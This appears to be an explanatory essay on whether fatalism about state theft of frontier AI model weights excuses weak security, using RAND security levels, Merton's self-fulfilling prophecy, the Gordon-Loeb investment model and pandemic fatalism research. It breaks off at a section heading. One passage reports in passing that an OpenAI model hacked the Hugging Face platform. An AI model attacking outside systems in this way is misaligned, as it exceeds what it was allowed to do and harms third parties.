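# Fatalism about the theft of AI model weights, and whether it excuses weak security

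## What weight theft is and which claims count as fatalism

Fatalism about weight theft is the belief that someone, most likely a foreign state, will steal the weights of advanced AI models whatever their developers do, so trying to protect them is of no use. Model weights are the numbers, stored as files, that training produces. Many people who study AI security think that a determined state could steal them from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of ability. Critics say that developers use this forecast as an excuse to spend too little on protection, which then makes theft likely. This is a serious charge, and it is easy to make against people who have only given an honest estimate, so the terms need to be defined carefully.

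### Weights and the stolen copy

A language model turns text into numbers, then predicts the next piece of text by multiplying and adding those numbers with its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. She judged that copying that much data out of a company is non-trivial but possible. A thief who succeeds has the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training.

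Customers never receive this file. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the output. This control over access lets the developer log requests, look for misuse, limit or close accounts, and withdraw a model altogether. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, so the developer can neither apply these controls nor recall the copy. The refusals that a developer trains into a model also offer little protection. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty list of motives, points out that a thief could train the safeguards away and use the result for mass surveillance or weapons development. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* raises a similar worry about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter.

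How much a state would gain from stealing weights is less clear. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, since a country short of chips could not match the original developer's prices. He also expects the weights alone to reveal the model's architecture but little about how the company trained it. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. Lohn (2026) gave an example in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos model from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But Lohn also called Chinese incentives mixed. Chinese developers compete more on reach and low cost than on peak ability, and the government in Beijing blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips. A forecast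 of theft therefore needs evidence that a state would want to steal the weights, as well as evidence that it could.

### Distillation

Press coverage often groups weight theft with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a competitor does it against the provider's terms. Toner describes a report in which Anthropic attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA were warning of large campaigns by six China-based firms against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

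A distiller gets training data but still needs his own training operation to use it, which is why Toner says that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. On the public evidence, she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave it more importance, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

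Weight theft and distillation call for different defences. Distillation works through the service the developer sells, so securing the weight files does not stop it. If distillation lets rivals catch up quickly, it makes stolen weights less valuable to them but does not make the weights easier to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

Attackers differ so much in skill and resources that the question "can someone steal the weights?" has no single answer. RAND, an American research institute, dealt with this in 2024 by grading protection according to the attacker it would probably defeat:

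| Security level | Attacker that the protection would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL5 corresponds roughly to what people mean by state-proof security, and RAND judged it not yet possible. Each level describes only the attacks a company can probably stop, so a company at SL3 may still lose its weights to criminals, and a company that falls short of SL5 does not necessarily lose them to every state that wants them. SL4 and SL5 also separate two kinds of attack that people often group together under "state actors". The same agency can treat a developer as one target among hundreds, which is the case SL4 covers,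 or as its most important operation of the year, which is the case SL5 covers.

### What the public knows about actual thefts

At the start of October 2026, Reuters wrote that few cases of stolen weights had come to light, in contrast to the many reports of distillation. It was covering letters from Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the weights illegally, and for an account of the companies' defences. He feared that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger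 humanity. The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

In April, before Khanna asked, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, as Banks's office announced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Axios published their questions to Amazon in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), including one about how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights.

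Thieves and intruders have reached other secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. A few months later hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner lists all three incidents. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, describes later ones. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. In October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and seen internal channels where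 staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

None of these accounts reports stolen weights, and OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain them. Most of the items taken were also much easier to carry than weights. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence that a researcher can memorize, whereas a weight file has to travel through a network or on a device. Mercor is an exception. Hackers took four terabytes from it, about the size Toner gives for a leading model, so they have already moved that much data out of a company in this industry, though from a supplier rather than a developer's weight store.

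What we can conclude from the shortage of known weight thefts depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee mentions the diplomatic consequences and the risk that the developer would tighten its security and block a second attempt. If the thief offered the model publicly, the developer could also identify it, for instance with a secret passphrase that only its own model had been trained to respond to.

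A company whose model weights are stolen may not find out, or may find out and not disclose it. Ten members of the House noted in a letter, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, that OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack came from OpenAI's own model, so it is only indirect evidence of how quickly the company would detect an attack by an outsider. On disclosure, a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, and the New York Times article that Toner cites for it dates from July 2024. Lohn found that the AI laws of California and New York make only "generic demands for incident reporting", and proposed that CISA order model providers to at least report breaches.

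Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. If such a theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, the absence of any public report should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If it had only a 20 per cent chance, the same absence should lower the estimate to about 44 per cent. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for quiet espionage by a state, so the observer's estimate should hardly change. The first is more reasonable for a thief who posts the weights online or sells them widely, so the scarcity of known cases is fair evidence that thefts of this kind have been rare for frontier models.

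Weight theft also differs from distillation in how visible it is to the developer. Every request from a distiller passes through the developer's servers and leaves a log, while a competent thief tries to leave no record.

Doubts about the record are not evidence of theft, however. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the figure but gives no evidence for it, and a spy on the staff would not necessarily have copied the weights.

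### A forecast, a fatalist belief and a spending policy

Three claims often appear together in this debate. The first is a forecast that theft is likely. The second is fatalism, the claim that theft will happen whatever the developer does. The third is a policy that the developer should spend little on preventing theft. The forecast alone doesn't justify the policy, though people argue as if it did.

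A forecast that a theft will probably happen can be correct without supporting fatalism. Suppose a cyclist leaves a £1,000 bicycle outside the same station every day. Her chance of losing it within a year is 90 per cent with a cheap cable lock and 60 per cent with a heavy steel lock that costs £80 more. She should expect to lose the bicycle with either lock, but she should still buy the heavy one because it cuts her expected loss from £900 to £600.

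The *level* is how likely theft is now, which is 90 per cent in the example. The *slope* is how much that likelihood falls with more protective effort, here 30 percentage points for £80. Suppose another cyclist lives in a village where thieves take one bicycle in fifty each year, and they lift it into a van with the lock still on. The level there is only 2 per cent, but the slope is zero, so spending the £80 would not reduce the risk. The villager has more reason for fatalism about locks than the commuter, even though her bicycle is less likely to be stolen.

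In symbols, let *p(s)* be the probability that a particular attacker steals the weights within a particular period when the developer spends *s* on protection. The forecast is that *p(s)* is high at present spending. Fatalism is a claim about the whole curve, namely that *p(s)* stays about the same at every *s* the developer could manage. If a theft would cause a loss *L*, an extra amount *d* of spending is worth it when

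[*p(s)* − *p(s + d)*] × *L* > *d*.

The level of theft risk matters only through the difference between the probability of theft with protection and without it. Protection can lower a 2 per cent risk by at most two percentage points, whereas a high risk leaves room for a large reduction.

A claim about the curve needs to state the attacker and the period, because the curve changes with both. It could be almost flat for a top-priority operation by a leading state and steep for a criminal gang. If so, a fatalist about the state would be plainly wrong to neglect the gang. According to Toner's summary of the RAND study, frontier companies could improve their security immediately in many areas, which suggests that the curve was not flat for every attacker in 2024. The period matters because almost any secret leaks eventually. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders.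 If that is right, a defence that delays a theft by six months protects much of the weights' value, even if the theft eventually succeeds.

People who make the gloomy forecast often conclude that security should be stronger. Coxon, who puts the figure at 90 per cent, wants mandatory background checks and security rules like those of defence contractors. A developer can favour low security spending without any view about theft. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. His objection is that security slows development, and someone who accepted it could still believe that the slope is steep. A company may also count only its own losses in *L* and leave out the national and global ones that worry Khanna. OpenAI denies neglecting security and says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals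 and states. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. To show that a developer is fatalistic, a critic therefore needs some sign that it thinks the slope is flat, since a small security budget and a pessimistic forecast are not enough.

There is almost no public data on how far the risk of theft falls as defences improve. Even a complete count of successful thefts would show only how much theft occurred under the defences companies already had. Khanna's request was more useful because he asked for the attempts and the defences together. A list of which attempts failed against which defences is about the closest companies could come to measuring the effect of better defences.

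## How expecting theft can make theft more likely

Without data on the slope, a developer has to guess how much protection would help, and its guess affects what happens next. A company that thinks protection is useless will buy little of it, and thieves find a poorly protected company easier to rob. Written out as an argument, the charge of fatalism goes like this:

1. A developer expects a capable state to steal its weights.
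2. It concludes that more protection would barely change the odds.
3. For that reason, it spends less on protection than it otherwise would.
4. The extra spending would in fact have made theft considerably less likely.
5. When a theft happens, the developer takes it as proof that protection was useless all along.

Therefore the developer's belief helps to cause the theft it predicts, and the prediction does not excuse the low spending.

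This full version of the argument is a reconstruction. Well-known critics of AI companies' security have supplied parts of it, but they mostly explain the weak security in other ways. The developer's motive is the hardest part to prove, because a developer can have both a gloomy forecast and a small security budget without one causing the other. Researchers have some experimental evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic that fatalism makes people do less to protect themselves, but it doesn't explain why a particular AI company chose its budget.

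### Why critics think security is weak

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Lock Down the Labs" in 2024 as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if that were its top priority, even after private companies ran a crash programme to improve security. Only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. But he says the size of the task "shouldn't lead to fatalism". He thought the Chinese government had not yet grasped how important advanced AI would be, so companies only had to stay ahead of its current espionage, then tighten security with government help as the espionage intensified.

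Aschenbrenner warns his readers against fatalism but doesn't accuse the companies of it. He blames their weak security on start-up attitudes and commercial interests. When the subject comes up, he writes, people at the companies agree that "of course, we'll all be in a bunker" and smirk. They sound more like people who expect strong security to arrive later than people who think it can't work.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closer to describing fatalism. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the company Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including current and former employees of AI companies. One researcher told them of a running joke among colleagues that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably seeing everything. Insiders also told the brothers that states were regularly stealing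 the weights of leading models. The brothers name no company or incident to support this, so it is hard to know how reliable the claim is.

The joke shows that some staff expected theft, but not that managers thought protection was futile. Harris and Harris think nearly the opposite, that most executives underestimate how effective state espionage can be, which would make them complacent. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with them about his old company. He thought its leaders know that China has probably penetrated the company and don't care, because better security would slow them down in the race, while bad security would bring at most a light penalty from the government. He stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, the leaders do expect theft, but their incentives explain why they spend too little on security, and they need not believe that protection is useless.

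The brothers do reject the fatalist inference in one passage, about algorithmic secrets. They advise readers to assume that the Chinese government already knows all the American companies' secrets of this kind, but call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" future ones. They don't say who offered it as a reason.

A fatalist could also quote Arnold (2025), who writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". But Arnold concludes that the most dangerous models need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances.

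Complacency, competition, fatalism and carelessness can all produce the same small security budget. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that people at these companies took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, which fits any of these explanations. The explanations differ in what would change the company's behaviour. A complacent executive should spend more after a frank briefing on what foreign intelligence services can do. The same briefing might lead a fatalist to spend less, since it makes the attacker look even harder to stop. A fatalist should respond better to evidence that a particular defence has stopped such an attacker. An executive who worries mainly about competitors would respond to neither, but might respond to a fine or to a rule that binds every company. A critic who wants to show that a company is fatalistic should therefore look at how it reacted to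 such briefings, evidence or rules.

### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the belief come true. The people who spread the belief can then cite the outcome as proof that they were right. Merton's example is an invented bank that is healthy in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. One Wednesday, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Without the rumour, it would have survived for years.

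The idea has since acquired other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists several, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

A forecast of theft is self-fulfilling only in some cases. Suppose a company could make theft unlikely by spending heavily on security, but it hears that theft is likely and gives up. The forecast was wrong about what the company could achieve, but it came true because the company believed it, as in the bank example. Now suppose theft would have been likely even with heavy spending. Then the forecast was right from the start. Giving up was still a mistake because it made theft even more likely, but it didn't make the forecast true.

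The developer also has more control than a depositor. Someone who trusts the Last National Bank and leaves her savings there will still lose them if everyone else withdraws. She can't stop the run by herself, so it makes sense for her to join the queue once it has formed. A developer sets its own security budget and can break the loop on its own, although it may fall behind its competitors while doing so.

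Merton thought people could break such loops only by dropping the belief that started them. He gave the example of white trade unionists in the United States, who kept black workers out of their unions on the ground that black workers broke strikes. The exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs except the ones employers offered during strikes, so they did break strikes. In industries where unions later admitted them, black strikebreakers almost disappeared. Data from unions that still excluded black workers could not have shown that admitting them would have this effect.

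In a footnote, Merton mentions the reverse pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people change their behaviour in response to it. Anyone who publicly warns about weight theft is trying to make such a prophecy. The same forecast, say a 90 per cent chance of theft, can therefore lead listeners to spend more on security if they think protection works, or to save their money if they think it doesn't.

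### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers called a purer version of this mistake the lazy argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. According to the argument, if you are going to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are not going to recover, calling one won't change that. Either you will recover or you won't, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

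Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate settles everything, so instead of denying fate he replied that it may link events together. If it is settled that you will recover from an illness, it may also be settled that you will do so by calling the doctor. His example was the myth of Laius, whom an oracle had told about his future son Oedipus. It would be absurd for Laius to conclude that he would have this son whether or not he slept with a woman.

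A company's spending on security helps determine whether its model weights are stolen. Fatalists overlook this when they argue that China will either get the weights or not, so the spending is either wasted or unnecessary. Even someone who believes the outcome is fated has no reason to save the money, since the weights may be fated to stay safe because the company paid to protect them.

Chrysippus's reply leaves open whether doctors help. Some illnesses kill every patient, treated or not, and someone who knew she had one could reasonably save the doctor's fee. His point is that she would need medical evidence that treatment was useless, and the fact that she will either live or die is not medical evidence. In the same way, a fatalist developer needs evidence that better security wouldn't make theft less likely.

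### A $10 billion example

These invented numbers illustrate the loop. Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $10 billion, and that a $300 million security programme would lower the chance of theft over the next few years from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. That reduction is worth 0.30 × $10 billion = $3 billion, ten times the programme's cost. Like the cyclist with the heavy lock, the developer should buy the programme even though theft remains more likely than not.

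Now suppose the developer wrongly believes that the programme would cut the risk by only 2 points, from 90 to 88 per cent. It values the programme at 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million, which is less than the price, so it declines. Its arithmetic and its forecast of the risk without the programme are both correct. Its only error is underestimating how much the programme would cut the risk, and as a result the chance of theft stays at 90 per cent.

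A theft then probably follows, and the managers say they expected it. They are partly right. If the programme works by stopping some of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, it would have stopped 30 in every 90, or one in three, and the other 60 would have succeeded anyway. After a single theft, nobody can tell whether the programme would have stopped it.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this kind of trap precisely in their 1993 paper *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player does the best he can given what the others do, and his beliefs about what they would do are correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still does the best he can given his beliefs, but those beliefs only need to match what he observes. He can stay wrong about what would follow from moves he never makes, because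 he never sees their results.

The developer in the example is in this position. It expects a 90 per cent risk of theft without the programme, and experience confirms this. It wrongly expects an 88 per cent risk with the programme, but never discovers the error because it never runs the programme. More experience without the programme wouldn't correct it. Suppose the managers start by giving even odds to two possibilities, that the programme would cut the risk to 60 per cent or only to 88. Both imply the same 90 per cent risk without the programme, so a theft without it should leave the odds even. If the managers treat the theft as evidence that protection is useless, they are making a mistake in reasoning as well as any mistake about security.

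If they ran the programme and could be sure that no theft followed, they should raise their estimate of the chance that it works well from 50 to about 77 per cent. If a theft followed, they should lower it to about 41 per cent. Real developers would learn less, because a competent thief may leave no trace.

They can also learn without waiting for a foreign state to attack. A company can hire a red team, specialists who attack its systems to find weaknesses, and compare how far they get before and after a change. For data centres, Harris and Harris recommend building a small prototype with one AI chip or a group of eight, letting a red team attack it, and fixing the weaknesses found before building anything large. Red teams may be less skilled than the best intelligence services, so their failure to get in would not prove that a state would fail too. But a defence that slows down a good red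 team is some evidence against a flat slope.

The loop can also make a false belief that security effort is pointless come true, because strong protection takes years to build. A security expert who works with frontier developers told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take them at least a year and a half to two years. He thought SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres designed for the purpose. Suppose a developer could reach SL4 in two years but doesn't start, because it thinks the effort is pointless. Two years later it trains a model that a foreign state badly wants, and it expects an attack within months. By then it can do little in time, so its false belief has become true because it acted on it. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense and the most serious form of the charge.

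### When low spending is rational

Not every company that neglects a very vulnerable asset is making a mistake. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the best-known mathematical case for this. Their model describes a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information. The vulnerability *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without any extra spending. *L* is the firm's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and the firm's net benefit is

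[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should choose the *z* that makes this as large as possible. As in the earlier rule for *p(s)*, what counts is the drop in risk. But the model adds an assumption about how the drop depends on the starting point, and Gordon and Loeb considered two families of curves:

- Class I: *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*
- Class II: *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. On a class I curve, a given amount of money removes the same proportion of the risk whatever the starting risk, so a more vulnerable asset justifies more spending. On a class II curve, spending reduces the risk only slightly when the asset is almost certain to be compromised. If *α* is 1 with *z* measured in billions of dollars, the first billion squares the probability. A 50 per cent risk falls by 25 points to 25 per cent, but a 90 per cent risk falls by only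 9 points to 81 per cent.

If an attack is certain and a successful one would lose the firm $10 billion, the first billion spent on security saves $2.5 billion at a starting risk of 50 per cent but only $900 million at 90 per cent. That is less than the billion spent, so at 90 per cent the firm should spend nothing. The table shows the best level of spending for each curve, with *β* also set to 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

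| Risk with no extra spending | Best spending, class I | Risk that remains | Best spending, class II | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | 10% | $0.4bn | 4% |
| 50% | $1.2bn | 22% | $1.8bn | 14% |
| 90% | $2.0bn | 30% | $0 | 90% |

The last row supports the best defence a developer accused of fatalism could offer. The developer could say that its weights are extremely vulnerable to states, that each extra dollar would achieve very little, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Gordon and Loeb similarly advise that a firm may do better to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. They found that, for both families of curves, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss.

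But this defence works only if the class II curve applies, and a high risk of theft doesn't show that it does. On the class I curve in the same row, the firm should spend $2 billion. The developer would still have to show how little its spending would achieve, which is what the critic asks it to do. The 37 per cent limit doesn't help the developer either. In the $10 billion example, the expected loss is $9 billion, so the limit is about $3.3 billion, far more than the programme's $300 million cost.

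The model also leaves little room for complete fatalism. Gordon and Loeb assume that some extra spending on security always lowers the risk a little, except when the information is perfectly safe or completely exposed. Their examples of exposed information are a retail price and a listed company's earnings for the last quarter, both of which are public. Someone who thinks no amount of security makes any difference to the risk of theft is treating the weights as if the company had already published them.

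Real security may not follow either curve. Both assume that each dollar does less good than the one before, but an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to the weights, each with an 11 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 90 per cent. Closing one route lowers it only to 89 per cent, closing ten lowers it to 69, and closing 15 lowers it to 44. A company that tried one measure at a time and checked the results might honestly conclude that security doesn't work, when it had only stopped too early. Harris and Harris found something similar in data centres, which had strong protection against one kind of intrusion and almost none against another.

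The little evidence available suggests that the shape of the curve depends on the attacker. Aschenbrenner thought the companies could make cheap progress against ordinary economic espionage, citing trading firms that keep their edge for years even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two weaknesses at the company, one that gave access to the weights of its most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said staff had reported both and the company left them open for months. This is one anonymous account, but if it is true, the first improvements should have been cheap and useful. The estimate Aschenbrenner cites is much less encouraging for a company acting alone against a top-priority Chinese operation. The gains there seem to come mainly from a very large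 effort with government help.

### Losses to outsiders

Gordon and Loeb's model includes only the firm's own losses. They say they did not intend it for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic, and many people who worry about weight theft believe such theft involves both. If a stolen AI model helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer.

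This gives a developer a reason to spend too little even if it knows exactly how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose that in the $10 billion example, only $900 million of the loss would fall on the developer and the rest on other people. The programme still cuts the risk by 30 points and saves $3 billion in all. But the developer's share of that saving is only $270 million, less than the programme's $300 million price, so it declines, as a fatalist would, without holding any false belief.

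Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) argues that cyberattacks in general impose such costs, which may lead private firms to "rational underinvestment" in security. The former OpenAI researcher's guess about the slap on the wrist is a cruder version of this argument, applied to the people who decide on security, who would gain a great deal from winning the race and lose little personally from a theft.

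Counting outsiders' losses can also overturn the strongest case for low spending. On the class II curve, with a 90 per cent risk and a $10 billion loss, the best spending was zero, but some spending becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $10.5 billion. If theft would cost other people another $40 billion, the best spending for society as a whole is nearly $15 billion, which would cut the risk to 19 per cent. The model may not have been intended for losses this large. But it excludes catastrophic losses because most people would pay extra to avoid one, so a more realistic calculation would probably support even more protection.

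Competition makes the problem worse. Aschenbrenner calls it a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Security measures that slow research by 10 per cent could make one company fall behind its rivals. If every American company accepted the same delay, he argues, the country would advance at 90 per cent of full speed but keep its lead, which is far better than advancing at full speed and having China steal the results at once. A company that would accept the delay if its rivals did may refuse to accept it alone. Some developers' safety frameworks make their strongest protections depend on what rivals do.

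So a critic who wants better security needs to know which problem a company has. A developer that misjudges the slope might change its mind after a convincing test, but the one that would bear only $900 million of the loss already judges the slope correctly and needs a different incentive. Arnold proposes that the government treat security spending as a joint investment with the companies. If the government paid $100 million of the $300 million programme, the developer would pay $200 million for a $270 million benefit to itself, so it would agree.

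## Two tests outside AI: a pandemic experiment and British air defence

No known study measures whether a belief in inevitable theft lowers what AI developers spend on security. The nearest research concerns ordinary computer users and students, and does not measure effects on spending. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) proposes that a sense of helplessness may lead people to neglect protective habits. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) found that computing students were interested in security but doubted their own ability, and raised the possibility, for future work to examine, that they were becoming resigned.

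Two cases outside AI come closer to testing the mechanism. In the first, economists gave randomly chosen people different information about how easily COVID-19 spreads, then asked which precautions they would take. In the second, a leading British politician told Parliament in 1932 that nothing could stop bombers, a claim the German air force tested in 1940.

### A COVID-19 experiment

*Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, run between 26 and 29 March 2020. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read that a person with the virus would infect two others on average, another read that the person would infect five, and the third read neither message. Both figures came from epidemiological studies.

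Most participants started with a far gloomier view than the experts. On average, they thought one infected person would infect 28 others, while expert estimates ranged from one to six. The messages only partly corrected this. Afterwards, the average estimate was about 29 among people who had read no message, 26 among those told the number was five, and 21 among those told it was two.

The researchers then asked how likely people would be to wash their hands often, work from home and avoid meeting anyone at high risk if the outbreak was still going on in a week or in two months. Each additional person that participants believed a carrier would infect made them about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk, and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often. Akesson and colleagues call this the "fatalism effect".

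They explain it by what people think precautions can achieve. Someone who believes the virus spreads very easily expects to catch it even if she is careful, so being careful seems less worthwhile. Raising her estimate of the level of risk therefore makes the slope look flatter. Suppose, for example, that she will come across ten infected people over a winter, that each meeting carries the same chance of infection, and that caution would cut the ten meetings to five.

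| Chance of infection at each meeting | Risk over the winter without caution | Risk with caution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 65% | 41% | 24 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

Caution helps most in the middle row. If she wrongly believes she is in the bottom row, she will reach the wrong conclusion even though her reasoning is sound, like the developer who underestimated the $300 million security programme.

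The random assignment is the experiment's main strength. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a paper on attitudes to China's zero-COVID policy, cites other studies in which people with fatalistic beliefs were less willing to take or support precautions. But that correlation could arise because people who dislike precautions talk themselves into fatalism, as critics suspect AI developers of doing. Akesson and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who was told two and who was told five, so a prior dislike of handwashing could not explain the difference between the groups.

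But the messages themselves had a small effect. The two groups' average beliefs about how many people a carrier infects differed by about five, which implies a gap of roughly 2.5 points in willingness to avoid people at high risk and a little over one point for handwashing. The researchers extrapolate to estimate that if Americans' beliefs rose by eight people per carrier, the loss of life from reduced handwashing would be worth $3.7 billion, but this assumes that people do what they say they will.

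The experiment recorded only stated intentions, within minutes of the message. The result for avoiding people at high risk was statistically significant at both one week and two months. The result for handwashing was significant only at two months and became marginal under another statistical method. Working from home showed no clear effect. The participants came from a paid online panel, and three quarters were under 45. The analysis also assumes that the number changed people's intentions only by changing how infectious they thought the virus was. If reading "five" also made them more despondent about the pandemic in general, that despondency may account for some of the effect.

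If the explanation is right, the effect should be strongest among the people who began with the most exaggerated beliefs. When the researchers split the sample by initial belief, the results pointed towards fatalism in every group, except for handwashing among those with the highest initial estimates. The groups were too small to say whether this exception was more than chance.

### When frightening messages work

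Psychologists have for decades studied fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to get people to act against it. If fear commonly led to fatalism, such messages should often backfire. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that the messages generally work. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its advice by 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would follow its advice more closely than one who didn't about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

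Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective or that they were capable of doing it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated these two kinds of reassurance, using 158 comparisons with nearly 20,000 people. Fear appeals that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for those that did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference.

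Some of the messages cast doubt on their own advice, such as by warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. A strict theory of fatalism predicts that these messages should do harm, but their average effect across 17 comparisons was still positive, at 0.23. Those comparisons covered only about 1,300 people, too few to tell whether casting doubt on the advice is worse than not mentioning whether it works. Still, they give no sign that the doubt made people give up.

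Results vary widely between experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues include one from 1966 with about 240 people at each of three levels of reassurance. The effect of fear on behaviour rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 1.71 as the reassurance grew. In a much smaller experiment from 2009, fear had about the same effect with reassurance (0.52) as without it (0.59).

These findings can be reconciled with the pandemic experiment. A message that a virus is extremely infectious suggests that handwashing may be useless, whereas a typical fear appeal, which tells smokers that smoking may kill them, doesn't suggest that quitting is useless. People's starting points also matter. Someone who has hardly thought about a danger may move from the top row of the table to the middle row when she hears about it, and so become more careful. Participants who already believed that each carrier infects 28 others may have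 been near the bottom row, where more alarm makes care look pointless. Neither set of results tests this explanation directly.

If it is right, a briefing on foreign spies should include evidence that particular defences work. People may also try harder for a goal they think they can reach.

But the research on fear appeals is only distantly related to corporate budgets. About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. They also mention an earlier, much smaller meta-analysis that found no clear effect on behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they must keep doing, and protecting model weights takes years of repeated effort.

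### "The bomber will always get through"

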